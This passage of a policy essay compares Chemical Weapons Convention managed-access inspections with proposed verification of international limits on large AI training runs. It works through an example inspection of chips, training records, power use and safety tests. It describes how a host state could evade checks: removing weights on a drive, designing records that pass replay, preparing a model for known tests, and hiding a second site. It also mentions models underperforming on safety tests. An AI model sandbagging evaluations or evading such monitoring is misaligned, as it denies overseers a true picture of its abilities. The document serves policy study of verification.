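The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because a factory accused of making nerve gas may contain legitimate commercial or military secrets. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that any member state can request a challenge inspection of any suspected facility, declared or undeclared, in another member state. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure, called managed access.

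No inspector may come from the accusing or the accused state. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it covers is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

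The host learns the location of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of an undeclared site, access can take up to another 108 hours, so in the slowest case the host has at least five days' notice. Inspectors can get into many declared facilities much sooner because the two sides don't have to negotiate the boundary from scratch.

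A five-day delay would matter more for AI than for chemicals, because nerve gas production can leave traces that inspectors find in soil or on walls, while an operator can stop a training run and delete the files within hours. Moving 100,000 processors is harder, and the inspectors log vehicles leaving the site. However, the rules exempt people on foot and in private cars from inspection, so someone could carry the weights out on a drive.

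No member state had requested a challenge inspection by 2020, when Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". The rules for managed access are well developed, but they have not been tested in a real dispute, so there is little evidence of how a hostile host would behave.

Baker and colleagues would rely less on surprise and more on continuous records. Each state would confidentially declare its large groups of AI chips and what they had been used for. Inspectors would check that the declared work happened and followed the rules, that the declared chips had not been used for anything else, and that no large group of chips had been left undeclared. The study covers only large-scale work, meaning work that uses thousands of chips over several months.

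It describes six ways to make these checks. Three use technology: security features in the AI chips, devices that record traffic between them, and sensors that measure power and other physical signs. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. The study concludes that all the technical methods still need substantial research, while some of the others could start soon. It is a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed.

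### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size unless it passes agreed safety tests. One of them declares an air-gapped site with 100,000 AI chips. It says that over the past 90 days, 60,000 chips trained a new model, 30,000 ran older models and 10,000 forecast the weather. A team from third countries arrives to check these claims.

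| Subject | What the host declares | What the inspectors see | What the host shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Location, floor plan, power supply | Exits and rooms they pick at random | Alarm systems, guard rotas |
| Chips | Number, owner, serial numbers | 50 chips of their choice; power records | Other equipment, under covers |
| Training | Weights, data and code, all encrypted | Whether selected parts match when repeated | The weights, data and code themselves |
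| Safety tests | Results | Pass or fail on a repeat test | The model's answers |

The training records are the most sensitive part, and the two sides check them in a room that neither controls alone. The inspectors bring their own computers so they can trust the results. The host controls the outside of the room, blocks radio signals and searches the inspectors for storage drives when they leave. The data is encrypted before it enters the room, and only a short, agreed answer is released.

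During the run, the host had to save copies of the model at regular intervals and submit a digital fingerprint of each one, so it can't invent new records afterwards. The inspectors pick hours of training at random and repeat them. If their cluster has 1,000 chips of the same kind as the host's 60,000, it needs 60 hours to repeat one hour of training. In 90 days it can repeat 36 of the run's 2,160 hours. If the host falsified a tenth of the hours, the inspectors have about a 98% chance of picking at least one of them, but only a 30% chance if it falsified 1%. The test also assumes that false records would fail when repeated, and Baker and colleagues warn that a host might design data and code so that they pass.

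Next the inspectors compare the power records with the declared work. If their estimates have an error of 3%, the host could have used the equivalent of 3,000 chips for the whole 90 days without creating a clear discrepancy, which already meets the study's definition of large-scale work. A more precise check would need a sensor on nearly every chip. The host's most protected rooms would then have to contain thousands of devices that its rival had helped to design. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design, and that the host scan the devices and take some apart.

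Limiting an inspector to yes-or-no answers, like limiting how much data can leave a facility, protects a model's weights much better than it protects the methods used to train it. A thousand such answers total only 125 bytes, far too few to hold a model's weights but enough to hold DeepMind's 2022 training advice. An inspector who could choose the questions might use them to find out whether the host uses a particular technique. The host can reduce this risk by approving every test in advance and releasing a single verdict for all of them, but it would then know what the tests were looking for and could prepare the model to pass.

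Even an honest verdict can miss a dangerous ability, because the model might do worse on the tests than it could, or the tests might not cover that ability. Inspectors also can't see what happens to a copy of the weights that someone takes elsewhere. Running that copy for a few users would need too few chips for most of these checks to detect.

The host might also have an undeclared second site. Satellites could miss a site that is small, underground or disguised, so inspectors would try to trace chips from the factory to their present owners. They would also depend on people with knowledge of the site to report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each person in a group of that size had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. If the host divided the work so that only 25 people understood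 what the second site was for, the chance would fall to 22%. Dividing the work to protect the site's methods from spies would therefore also make a violation harder for inspectors to discover.
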